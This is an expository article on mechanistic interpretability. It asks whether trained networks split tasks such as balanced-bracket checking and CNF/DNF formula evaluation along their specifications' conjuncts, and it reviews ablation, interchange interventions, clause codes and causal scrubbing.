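# Do Trained Neural Networks Compute a Task the Way Its Written Specification Divides It?

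## What it means for a mechanism to match a specification

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers use a training procedure, rather than setting the weights by hand, to adjust them on examples of a task until the network's outputs are right. The trained network's *mechanism* is the series of steps by which it turns an input into an output. Nobody wrote those steps down, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work them out after training.

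A task often has a written *specification*, a statement in formal or ordinary language of what a system must do. Conditions joined by "and" must all hold, and each is called a *conjunct*. Some inputs may require different treatment from others, and each such branch is called a *case*. A programmer working from a specification tends to keep these divisions, writing a function for each condition and a branch for each case. A network learns only from examples, so it may divide the work in the same way, in some other way, or in no way that anyone can identify.

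Anyone who hopes to check a network against its specification line by line can't safely guess how the network does the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the wrap-around arithmetic of a clock face. People might do such sums with simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

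### One task, many specifications

Take strings made of opening and closing brackets. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, write the rule for a balanced string as two equations. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing ones. A string of length n is balanced when

- o(n) = c(n), and
- o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

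The string `(())` passes both conditions. The string `(()` fails only the first. The string `())(` has two brackets of each kind, but after three symbols the closing ones lead by two to one, so it fails only the second.

Computer scientists more often define the same strings by a recursive grammar. A string is balanced if it is empty, or if it consists of an opening bracket, a balanced string, a closing bracket and another balanced string. This definition has two cases and no counting. A running total of opening minus closing brackets shows that it picks out the same strings. In a non-empty string that meets both equations, the total first rises to 1 and must end at 0. The closing bracket at which it first returns to 0 is the partner of the first opening bracket. The string between these partners and the string after them each meet both equations, so the argument repeats on these shorter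 strings until nothing remains. Conversely, every use of the grammar adds one bracket of each kind, the opening one first, so the resulting string meets both equations.

Other specifications would define the task equally well. For example, one could repeatedly delete "()" from the string and accept it if nothing is left. The number of conjuncts also depends on the writer, because the second equation is one line but abbreviates n separate inequalities. We therefore can't say whether a network follows the structure of the task until we choose a particular specification.

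Logic offers a tidier example. Suppose a doorkeeper admits visitors who have a passport (p) or an identity card (q), and who also have a ticket (r) or an invitation (s):

(p or q) and (r or s)

This formula is in *conjunctive normal form*, or CNF: an "and" of *clauses*, each of which joins a few variables by "or". Multiplying out the brackets gives the *disjunctive normal form*, or DNF, an "or" of clauses that each join variables by "and":

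(p and r) or (p and s) or (q and r) or (q and s)

De Morgan's rules provide a third version. They state that "not (A and B)" equals "(not A) or (not B)", and that "not (A or B)" equals "(not A) and (not B)". Applied to the doorkeeper's rule, they give

not [ (not p and not q) or (not r and not s) ]

In words, the rule is to turn away anyone with no identity document and anyone with neither a ticket nor an invitation, and to admit everyone else. All three formulas accept the same nine of the sixteen possible combinations of papers.

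The formulas divide the work differently, though. The CNF has two parts and the DNF has four. A CNF with ten clauses of two variables each, with no variable repeated, expands to a DNF with 1,024 terms. The De Morgan version has the same parts as the CNF, but negated. A detector for "no identity document" carries the same information as a detector for "some identity document", so a network part that detects when a conjunct is false still corresponds to that conjunct.

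### The parts of a network

A *neuron* multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the *bias*, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the *ReLU*, max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and a layer between input and output is a *hidden layer*. The network's final scores are called *logits*. There is one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. A yes-or-no task needs only one logit, where a positive value means "yes".

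Two small networks can compute the rule "A and B" in different ways. A and B each equal 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The first network has one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(A + B − 1), and the logit h − ½. The second has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(1 − A), which is active when A fails, and h₂ = ReLU(1 − B), which is active when B fails. Its logit is ½ − h₁ − h₂.

| A | B | Logit, one-neuron network | Logit, two-neuron network | Answer of both |
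|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ | −1½ | no |
| 1 | 0 | −½ | −½ | no |
| 0 | 1 | −½ | −½ | no |
| 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | yes |

Training finds weights like these by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly computes how the error would respond to a small change in each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Many developers add *weight decay*, a pull towards small weights. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) writes this pull as a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², added to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty is the sum of the squares of all weights, multiplied by a constant that sets the pull's strength.

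Most of the larger networks in this field are *transformers*, the design behind today's language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that much later work has adopted. The input is a row of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single brackets. The *embedding* turns each token into a list of numbers. This list starts a running sum at the token's position, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results to it.

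Each layer is either an attention layer or an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron). An attention layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every position it can attend to and brings over a mixture of their information in those proportions. An MLP is a stack of neurons that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the residual stream into logits. For the bracket task, a head that attended equally to all symbols could compute the share of opening brackets, and an MLP could then test whether that share is one half.

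The parts of a network that do distinct jobs need not be individual heads or neurons. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. A part may be a neuron, a head, a direction in the residual stream or a scattered subset of the weights.

### Ablation and interchange interventions

*Ablation* means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what it contributed. Setting h₁ to zero in the two-neuron network changes the logit to ½ − h₂, which is positive whenever B holds, so the output still depends on B but no longer on A. Setting h to zero in the one-neuron network makes the logit −½ for every input, so the output no longer depends on either condition.

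The choice of replacement value matters. Researchers have used zero, the part's average value, and its value on a randomly chosen input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways any of these can do damage. Deletion removes information that later steps needed, and spoofing inserts false information. Consider a network with hidden neurons h₁ = A and h₂ = B and the logit h₁ + h₂ − 1½. It has a separate neuron for each condition, yet setting h₁ to zero makes it refuse everything, because zero there means "A is false". Setting h₁ to 1 cleanly removes the test of A, leaving a network that tests B alone.

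Li and Janson propose using whichever constant does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, with sentences that the model completes with one of two names. For the median component, their method did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as random values and 33% as much as averages. Most of the damage from the usual replacements in that test was spoofing.

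An *interchange intervention* tests what an internal value stands for. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and a donor input, copies one internal value from the donor run into the base run, and lets the rest of the computation continue. Suppose A is false and B is true in the base, and the reverse in the donor, so the correct answer to each is "no". If h₁ stands for condition A, copying it should change the base answer to "yes", the correct answer when A and B are both true. This happens in the two-neuron network. In the one-neuron network, h is 0 in both runs, so the answer stays "no", which shows that h does not stand for A.

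### Three outcomes

Three things can come out of a comparison between a network and the specification "A and B".

The first is a *matching decomposition*, in which the network's computation divides along the conjuncts or cases of the specification. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, describe what ablation should then show. In one of their tasks, an image follows the rule if one shape lies inside another and the two touch. If the network has a separate detector for each condition, removing the "inside" detector should make it fail on examples that depend on "inside" but leave its performance on those that depend on "contact" largely intact. If the network has learned only the combination, for instance by comparing images with stored templates, ablation should hurt performance on both kinds of example equally.

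However, a single ablation can damage both conditions equally even in a network with a separate detector for each, because the network must combine the detectors' results somewhere, and removing that part disables both. The toy networks receive A and B as inputs. A real network has to compute them from pixels or brackets, so the experimenter has to look for separate parts in that computation, before the results are combined.

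An *alternative decomposition* is a division that people can read but that the specification does not contain. For example, a network might apply the doorkeeper's rule in its DNF form, with one detector for each of the four pairs of papers. Without the detector for "passport and ticket", it wrongly refuses exactly one of the sixteen combinations, the visitor who has only those two papers. Another network might have one failure detector per CNF clause. Without its detector for missing identity documents, it wrongly admits three combinations, all of them without a passport or identity card. Both networks have separable parts, but the parts differ, and an experimenter who only sorted the errors by CNF clause could overlook the four parts of the DNF network. Finding an alternative decomposition usually takes a new hypothesis about what the parts might be.

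The remaining outcome is that investigators have *found no compact decomposition*. Each ablation harms A and B together, and no other way of sorting the errors reveals a consistent pattern. The decomposition must be compact because every network has a complete but useless description. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, a circuit is always a trivial interpretation of itself. We say "found" because the outcome depends as much on the search as on the network. The Fourier method for modular addition, for example, was in the weights before anyone recognised it. A single network can also be mixed, with a separate part for one conjunct while the rest stays entangled.

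### Why perfect accuracy does not decide between them

A perfect test score leaves two gaps, and more testing can close only one of them.

Testing can close the gap between the examples and the function. Li and colleagues built a bracket data set in which every string either satisfied both equations or violated both, so a network that only counts brackets gets every string right, as does one that applies the full rule. They trained 270 small transformers, all of which reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings with equal counts in an impossible order, one group of networks rejected most of them, as the full rule requires, and another accepted nearly all. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, shifted the proportion of networks that learned each rule by changing how heavily training weighted the strings that were "almost nested" or "almost equal".

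The choice of inputs also matters in ablation experiments. When Li and colleagues forced all attention heads to spread their attention evenly, accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average on familiar strings but changed a lot on the unfamiliar strings. Ablating parts of a network on strings where the two conjuncts always agree will reveal little about whether the network computes them separately.

A network that passes a test on every possible input certainly computes the specified function, but its mechanism is still uncertain, as the one-neuron and two-neuron networks prove. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out how much the mechanism can vary when the function is fixed, for networks with one hidden layer and no ReLU. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden values, and multiplies those by a matrix W₂ to get the output. Replacing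 W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden values but not the output. This leaves so much freedom that, for a task about a hierarchy of items, the team could pick a solution whose hidden values, plotted as points, drew an elephant.

Some training pressures limit that freedom. Weight decay pushes a network toward solutions with the smallest weights, and among those solutions the training data determine how similar any two inputs look in the hidden layer. Robustness to noise in the weights has a comparable effect. Good performance on new data does not limit the hidden layer in this way, so a better test score is not evidence that the hidden layer reflects the task.

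Networks produced by ordinary training also vary. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers used interchange interventions to find the smallest set of hidden neurons that carried the answer in more than 90% of trials. This set had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A difference in size need not mean a different algorithm, since one network may spread the same quantity over more neurons. The paper also constructs a clearer example, a network with feedback loops and a simple chain whose outputs have the same probability distribution at a given delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell the two apart, but recording a single interior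 neuron gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct one after about 17 trials.

Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can handle strings with several bracket types while one layer's attention is close to random. The transformers they trained were at least 97% accurate, but their attention typically did not follow the textbook method of keeping a stack of unclosed brackets. This evidence covers only attention patterns, so a stack could in principle exist elsewhere in the network.

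Evidence about the mechanism therefore has to come from inside the network, but that evidence can also be ambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a small network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is true, and counts 85 different circuits in it that each reproduce the behaviour perfectly.

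## Networks trained on logical formulas

Logical formulas are a good place to start because the experimenter picks the formula and knows every clause. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) drew formulas at random, generated strings of zeros and ones, and labelled each string by whether it made the formula true. They then trained small networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and usually a single output neuron, on these examples. The networks never received the formula itself, whereas the 2-SAT network in the next section takes a formula as its input.

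### How one clause spreads over several neurons

The first formulas were DNFs that sorted sixteen variables into eight pairs:

(x₃ and x₁₁) or (x₉ and x₁₃) or (x₂ and x₆) or … or (x₁ and x₁₄)

Logicians call such a formula read-once because no variable repeats, and a later section covers a theorem about training networks on such formulas. A single neuron can compute one of these clauses exactly, as ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − 1), just as the one-neuron network computes "A and B". The network had sixteen hidden neurons, enough for each of the eight clauses to have its own neuron, with eight unused.

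Training produced a less tidy arrangement, in which each clause had a group of neurons with positive weights on both of its variables. The clause "x₃ and x₁₁" had six neurons, and "x₉ and x₁₃" had four. The groups overlapped, and one neuron belonged to four of them. Adler and colleagues call each group a clause's code, and the whole arrangement *feature channel coding*. Every neuron in the code for "x₃ and x₁₁" computes a soft version of that "and", ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b), where training sets b along with the weights. If a clause contains a negated variable, its code has a negative weight on that variable.

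Overlapping codes can cause false positives. If only x₃ and x₄ are true, the answer should be "no" because they belong to different clauses, but two neurons have positive weights on both and respond much as they would to a satisfied clause. When x₃ and x₁₁, which belong to the same clause, are both true, six neurons activate, so the output neuron receives a stronger signal.

Other hidden neurons help cancel the false alarm. When active, hidden neurons with a positive output weight (*positive witnesses*) push the answer towards "yes", and those with a negative output weight (*negative witnesses*) push it towards "no". Negative witnesses in this network tended to have weights of opposite sign on a clause's two variables, so one variable alone could activate them, but both together mostly cancelled out. One negative witness with positive weights on both x₃ and x₄ offset the false alarm.

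To recover the formula from the codes, Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and paired each variable with the one whose column of weights correlated most strongly with its own. They tested this method on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and amount of training data. When the network had enough data to do well on new inputs, the method almost always recovered the entire formula.

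A neuron's bias shows whether it computes an "and" or an "or". A neuron that computes "and" needs a negative bias, unlike one that computes "or", because it must stay inactive when only one of its variables is true. Over ten training runs, the average bias of the positive witnesses was −0.61 for formulas made of "and" pairs. For the plain "or" of all sixteen variables, it was 0.0079, and no bias in those networks exceeded 0.0306 in absolute value.

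### A network that detects violated clauses

Adler and colleagues then turned to CNF, with sixteen inputs, sixteen hidden neurons and eight clauses of two variables each:

(x₃ or x₁₁) and (x₉ or x₁₂) and (x₂ or x₈) and … and (x₆ or x₁₅)

Each variable was true with probability 0.75, independently of the others, so the formula was true for about 60% of inputs. The researchers expected the hidden layer to detect each satisfied clause and the output neuron to combine the results with an "and".

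The few positive witnesses in the trained network showed no interesting pattern. Most of the hidden neurons were negative witnesses, and these had clear codes made of *negative* weights on both variables of a clause. In idealised form such a neuron computes ReLU(1 − x₃ − x₁₁), which is 1 when both variables are false and 0 otherwise. It detects that the clause has failed. One strong signal of this kind drives the output to "no", and without any, the small contributions of the positive witnesses are enough for a "yes". The network therefore computes

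not [ (not x₃ and not x₁₁) or (not x₉ and not x₁₂) or … or (not x₆ and not x₁₅) ]

This is the De Morgan version of the formula, like the third version of the doorkeeper's rule. The network has one code for each of the specification's eight clauses, and each code groups the same variables as its clause. The only difference is that each code represents the negation of its clause, so this is still a matching decomposition. The network did not learn the formula's ordinary DNF, which would have 256 terms. But someone who searched the network for neurons that switch on when a clause holds would find very little.

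### Why violations and not satisfied clauses?

The evidence for this result is weaker than for the DNF networks. Adler and colleagues report "very consistent results" across random CNF formulas, but they do not say how many they tested, and they show the weights for one. All the formulas had the same shape and the same input distribution. They infer the result from the pattern of weights, with no ablations to confirm it.

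Part of the explanation may be simple arithmetic. The table compares the two kinds of neuron for a clause "x or y".

| x | y | x or y | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(1 − x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The violation detector outputs 0 for every way of satisfying the clause. The plain sum is higher when the clause is doubly satisfied, which matters when the output neuron adds up eight clauses. An input with seven doubly satisfied clauses and one violated clause scores 14, while an input that satisfies every clause exactly once scores only 8. Changing the weights of a single ReLU neuron can't fix this. To give the same positive output for all three satisfied rows, the neuron would need the same incoming sum for each, and by linearity the violated row would then have that sum too.

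Detecting a satisfied clause is possible, but it takes more than one neuron. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes a hand-built network that counts the satisfied clauses of a CNF exactly, with two hidden layers and two neurons per clause in the second. For the eight-clause formula, one hidden layer would be enough. One neuron would add up all sixteen variables, and eight more would each subtract ReLU(x + y − 1) to correct for a clause with both variables true. The network had room for these nine neurons, but eight violation detectors can do the same task.

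The inputs also favour detecting violations. For eight independent conditions to all hold on about half of the inputs, each must hold about 92% of the time. In this experiment each clause held for fifteen inputs in sixteen. Knowing that one clause is satisfied therefore barely helps predict the label, whereas a single violated clause makes it false. About 79% of the inputs labelled false violated exactly one clause, so the network had to detect a violation of any single clause. Adler and colleagues found that the mix of labels in training also affected their DNF networks. About half of the hidden neurons were negative witnesses when the labels were balanced, but very few were when 90% of examples were labelled true.

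The two experiments are also more alike than their formulas make them look. The negation of a CNF is a DNF, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, uses this to turn one learning problem into the other by exchanging the labels. If we do that here and also swap the zeros and ones in the input, the CNF task becomes a DNF task with eight pairs, in which an average of four of the sixteen variables are true. The first experiment also had eight pairs, with between two and six true variables and an average of four. The CNF result therefore nearly repeats the DNF result in a different form, so it shouldn't count as an independent finding.

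Adler and colleagues suggest that the network tends to learn DNF formulas. A narrower reading that fits both experiments is that a hidden ReLU neuron easily detects a conjunction, and the sign of its output weight determines which answer that conjunction supports. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) use a one-to-one correspondence between DNF formulas and a related kind of network, which has two layers and discrete weights. They find that interpretable features emerge when a Monte Carlo algorithm trains these networks.

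The single output neuron may matter too, since it only adds up evidence and compares the total with a threshold. A network that had to use "this clause holds" in several later computations might represent the clause differently. The experiments with more outputs used only DNFs. In one of them, two output neurons shared 32 hidden neurons, and each had its own formula of eight four-variable clauses over the same 32 variables. The network got both answers right on 97.3% of test inputs. Its hidden neurons split into a set with codes for the first formula, a set with codes for the second, and a set of negative witnesses used for both. With three formulas the split was similar but less clean, and accuracy fell to 95.05%.

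### When there are too many clauses

To see where the codes fail, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on DNFs over 32 variables. The formulas had between 2 and 64 clauses of four variables each, with ten random formulas per setting. The inputs labelled false were near misses that contained three of the four variables of some clause. Errors began to appear when there were about as many clauses as hidden neurons.

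A counting argument predicts this. In these networks about half of the hidden neurons were positive witnesses, and about half of their weights were positive. The negative weights are necessary, because a neuron with only positive weights could not tell four true variables in one clause from four in different clauses. With j hidden neurons and ℓ inputs, that leaves roughly jℓ/4 positive weights in positive witnesses. A clause uses four of them in each neuron of its code, so k clauses can have on average

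jℓ / 16k

coding neurons each. With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses the formula gives 2, almost exactly the number in the trained networks. Errors set in once the average fell below a value between 1.5 and 2, and they rose roughly in step with the number of clauses that had no coding neuron at all. The argument ignores overlaps between clauses. These matter more for two-variable clauses, and networks trained on those could handle many more of them.

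When codes ran out, the network started to make mistakes and did not switch to another readable method, so Adler and colleagues conclude that it has no "Plan B". However, codes are harder to identify in a crowded network. With 16 positive witnesses and random signs, an average clause would have 16 × (½)⁴ = 1 neuron with four positive weights by chance, and two per clause is only twice that. When Adler and colleagues compared their networks with random matrices, codes were more common in the networks, but the gap shrank as clauses were added. Near the limit, a match between a neuron's weights and a clause is therefore weak evidence that the neuron helps compute it.

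*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, gives better evidence that crowding causes the errors. The researchers trained a network with eight hidden neurons on eight four-variable clauses. It reached 78.7% accuracy and had clear codes for only four of the clauses. They then split every neuron in two, divided its incoming weights between the halves so that the total number of weights stayed the same, and trained the network further. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when they divided the weights at random and to 99.4% when they kept each clause's variables together. With the second method, all eight clauses had clear codes, but they had used the list of clauses to make the split.

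A code's position varies more than its content. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained a network of this type to 97.8% accuracy. They then removed three quarters of its first-layer weights, reset the others to their starting values and retrained it. The retrained network reached 96.3%, with the clause codes on different neurons. Across their runs, a code that had begun to form was more likely to disappear if its neuron already carried many others. Bebchuk and Shavit stress that this is a toy setting, and compare it to curing cancer in mice.

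The trained networks reached a limit of about one four-variable clause per neuron, but theory allows far more. A layer is in *superposition* when it represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is some property of the input, such as a true clause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known bounds. A layer of width m can store exponentially many features if only a few are active at once, but it can compute far fewer new ones. If a network of fixed depth and precision must be able to produce any list of d "and" pairs from a large family, d can be at most of order m²/log m. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers an easier case, in which every "and" has its own output unit. The shared layer then needs a width of order k log n to support the "and" of every pair of n features, of which k are active.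 Adler and colleagues note that their own networks do not really achieve superposition, because errors start at about the point where clauses outnumber neurons.

### Four ones in a row

In one further task, the network had to classify 128-bit strings by whether they contained four ones in a row. This specification was not written as a logical formula. Each string had six ones, all within a stretch of eight bits. With 128 hidden neurons and 10,000 training examples, the network reached 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

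One can write the rule as an "or" of 125 conjunctions, one for each place where a run of four ones can start. The network's weights matched this form. Each starting position had on average 12.77 positive witness neurons with four consecutive positive weights, and all of these neurons had a negative bias, as an "and" requires. A programmer might instead have specified the task as a counter that goes up at every one and returns to zero at every zero. The network does not divide the task that way, probably because a single hidden layer cannot carry a running count along the string.

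Adler and colleagues tested the codes by reading the activity of the positive witnesses and predicting a run of four wherever a complete code was active. Across 50 trained networks, with 2,000 inputs each, this method gave false alarms on 6.82% of the strings without a run and missed 7.66% of the strings with one, compared with 0.71% and 1.65% for the full networks. The codes also identified the exact set of starting positions for 82.63% of inputs, although the training labels said only "yes" or "no". So the codes account for most of the computation, but the rest of the network clearly makes the predictions more accurate.

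Successful decoding is limited evidence, because a clause may be readable from a hidden layer even if training did nothing to put it there and the output never uses it. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that a fixed linear formula can read the "and" of every pair of inputs, with a small error, from a layer with suitable *random* weights. In the networks of Adler and colleagues, the output weights give some evidence that the output does use the clauses, because the neurons with clause codes are the ones that push the answer in the right direction.

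### Shared neurons without clause codes

Networks that share neurons between clauses do not always form a group of neurons for each clause. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks with one hidden layer to output the "and" of each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs true at a time. The weights into each neuron took only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, in no visible order.

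Sorting the neurons by their weights on x and y shows how the network computes "x and y". If each neuron has a bias of 0.05 and we ignore the other inputs, the neurons behave as follows.

| x | y | Both weights high | High on x only | High on y only | Both weights low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

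Adding the two outer columns and subtracting the two inner ones gives 0.25 when x and y are both true and 0 otherwise, so multiplying by 4 gives the "and". Averaging over many neurons of each type reduces the noise from the other inputs. Every neuron contributes to every pair, and this was still true when Newgas provided enough neurons for each pair to have its own. A search for the neurons that belong to one clause would fail here, even though the method has a short description.

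The difference may come from the tasks. Adler and colleagues' formulas involve only a few specific combinations of variables, while Newgas's task treats all pairs alike and so does not favour neurons that specialise.

The loss function can also determine whether codes appear. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), which Shi and colleagues review, a network with 50 hidden neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. The network handled half of the inputs and ignored the others when it was trained on the squared error. When it was trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more, it gave each input a code of five to seven shared neurons. When the experimenters moved one input's activity onto the neurons of another input's code, the output switched to the second input in every pair they tried. The task involves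 no clauses, but the intervention shows that shared codes can control a network's output.

Nobody has yet followed clause codes through a deep network. Adler and colleagues took a small step toward this by placing an embedding, a matrix C₀ that mixes the variables, before the hidden layer. The first-layer weights W₁ then looked random, but the product W₁C₀ contained the usual codes. Bebchuk and Shavit found the same with fixed, random and learned embeddings. A second hidden layer is harder to analyze because one must first know which features the previous layer's neurons represent after their ReLUs. Adler and colleagues outline a layer-by-layer procedure but do not solve the problem of identifying those features.

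## Networks that check rules: balanced brackets and satisfiable formulas

The networks in the previous section had one hidden layer. A transformer with several layers can compute an intermediate result in one layer and use it in the next, much as a program can use the result of one step in another. Researchers have reverse-engineered two small transformers of this kind. One checks whether a string of brackets is balanced, and the other checks whether a logical formula is satisfiable.

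### The bracket classifier

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examines a transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and every position can attend to positions on both sides. It gives its answer at the position of a marker placed before the first bracket. It classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly but did poorly on deliberately difficult ones, so the team analysed only its behaviour on random strings.

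The team numbers layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer. Its account of the mechanism starts with head 0.0. At each position i, this head attends roughly equally to the bracket there and to all later brackets. An opening bracket contributes some vector h, and a closing bracket contributes almost exactly the opposite vector, −h. If pᵢ is the share of opening brackets from position i to the end of the string, the head's output is about

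pᵢh + (1 − pᵢ)(−h) = (2pᵢ − 1)h

This is zero when the two kinds of bracket are equally common, and it points along h when there are too many opening ones. The MLPs of the first two layers turn these values into yes-or-no results for two tests:

- the equal-count test, p₁ = ½, and
- the depth test, pᵢ ≤ ½ for every position i.

Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the equal-count test to the marker, and head 2.1 carries the result of the depth test. Head 2.1 attends mainly to positions where the depth test fails, so it detects violations, as the violated-clause detectors in the previous section do.

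The two tests are nearly the two equations that defined a balanced string earlier, but the depth test runs from right to left. The team thinks this is because the network gives its answer at the left end. The direction makes a difference to the individual conjunct:

| String | Equal counts | Depth test, left to right | Depth test, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | pass | pass | pass |
| `())(` | pass | fail | fail |
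| `((()` | fail | pass | fail |
| `()))` | fail | fail | pass |

Both versions of the depth test give the same result on strings with equal counts, so the complete rule accepts the same strings with either version. The versions can disagree when the counts are unequal, so an experimenter who sorted strings by the left-to-right equation would expect the wrong behaviour from head 2.1 on the last two strings.

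### Causal scrubbing

The team tested its account with causal scrubbing, a method that extends the interchange intervention. A hypothesis about a network specifies what information each part carries. If the hypothesis is right, replacing a part's value with its value on any other input for which that information is the same should not change the network's answer. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all at once and at random, and then measures how much the network's performance drops.

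Suppose the hypothesis is that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry only the equal-count result, that head 2.1 carries only the depth result, and that nothing else matters in the final step. A trial with the reference string `(())` could go like this:

1. For heads 1.0 and 2.0, draw two random strings that also have equal counts, say `)(()` and `())(`.
2. For head 2.1, draw a random string that also passes the depth test, say `()))`.
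3. For everything else that feeds into the final step, draw any string at all.
4. Run the network on each string, combine the resulting values in the final step, and compare the answer with the correct label for `(())`.

None of the three named strings is balanced, but the network should still output "balanced" if the hypothesis is right. A more detailed hypothesis also includes where each head gets its information, so the experimenter draws new strings for those earlier steps too. In tests of the team's most detailed hypothesis, a single trial combined values from up to 51 strings.

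Redwood Research takes replacement values from real inputs, rather than using zeros or averages, because the hypothesis is that a part carries no relevant information. This is a weaker claim than saying that the network would work without the part.

The measure of performance is the *loss*, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A confident mistake therefore costs a lot. The intact network had a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling the labels raised it to 4.30. *Loss recovered* places each hypothesis between these two values:

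loss recovered = 1 − (loss after scrubbing − 0.0003) / 4.30

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the equal-count test, head 2.1 the depth test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also states where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Instead states where head 2.1 gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
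| States both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. Only about 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57, which is 87% of the loss recovered on the team's scale. The team later admitted that its most detailed hypothesis does worse than such a constant guess. The hypothesis about the inputs of head 2.1 also does worse than the constant guess, and the one about the inputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 does barely better.

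In its defence, the team pointed out that the network is very confident, so each mistake by the scrubbed network adds a lot to the loss, and that rescaling its outputs would probably help a lot. The accuracy figures support this. Under the most detailed hypothesis, the scrubbed network still classifies 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The evidence is therefore good for the claim about which head carries which test, but much weaker for the claims about how the earlier layers compute the tests.

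### Where the classifier departs from the rule

The step from 88% to 93% came from a check that the specification does not contain. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 test whether the counts are equal and also whether the string starts with an opening bracket. The second test is logically redundant, because if a string with equal counts starts with a closing bracket, the rest of it has one opening bracket too many and fails the depth test anyway. The team could not tell from the 88% score that a check was missing. They found it by plotting the effect of head 2.0 on the answer. The effect was negative for many strings with equal counts, and all of those strings began with a closing bracket.

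Using proportions instead of counts is a smaller departure. The weights in an attention head add up to one, so the head naturally computes averages, and comparing a proportion with one half is equivalent to comparing two counts. Scrubbing the later heads can't show which quantity the network uses, because "p₁ = ½" and "equal counts" sort the strings identically. The evidence for proportions comes from the attention weights of head 0.0 and from a separate test. In that test, the team kept only the part of the head's output that the formula predicts and took the rest from random strings, and the score stayed at 88%. However, the score was still 84% when the team took the head's whole output from random strings on the paths to heads 1.0 and 2.0, so the measured contribution of this head is small.

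The network also does not keep the two tests fully separate. Head 2.0 should treat strings that fail only the depth test as balanced, but it pushed the answer towards "unbalanced" for about half of them. The team has some evidence that head 1.1 detects some depth failures and passes this information to head 2.0. Head 2.1 sometimes pushed towards "balanced" for strings that fail both tests. One reason is that head 0.0 also attends a little to earlier brackets, which makes the proportion less exact. Allowing for this raised the score of a hypothesis about head 2.1 from 77% to 84%.

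A higher score does not always mean a better hypothesis. The team could raise the same 77% to 84% by splitting the input of head 2.1 into several terms and drawing each from a different string. It rejected this improvement as an artefact because mixing strings had only diluted stray signals that the hypothesis did not explain. The scores also depend on the data. Random strings that pass the equal-count and first-bracket checks rarely fail the depth test, so the scores provide little evidence about the strings on which the depth test decides the answer.

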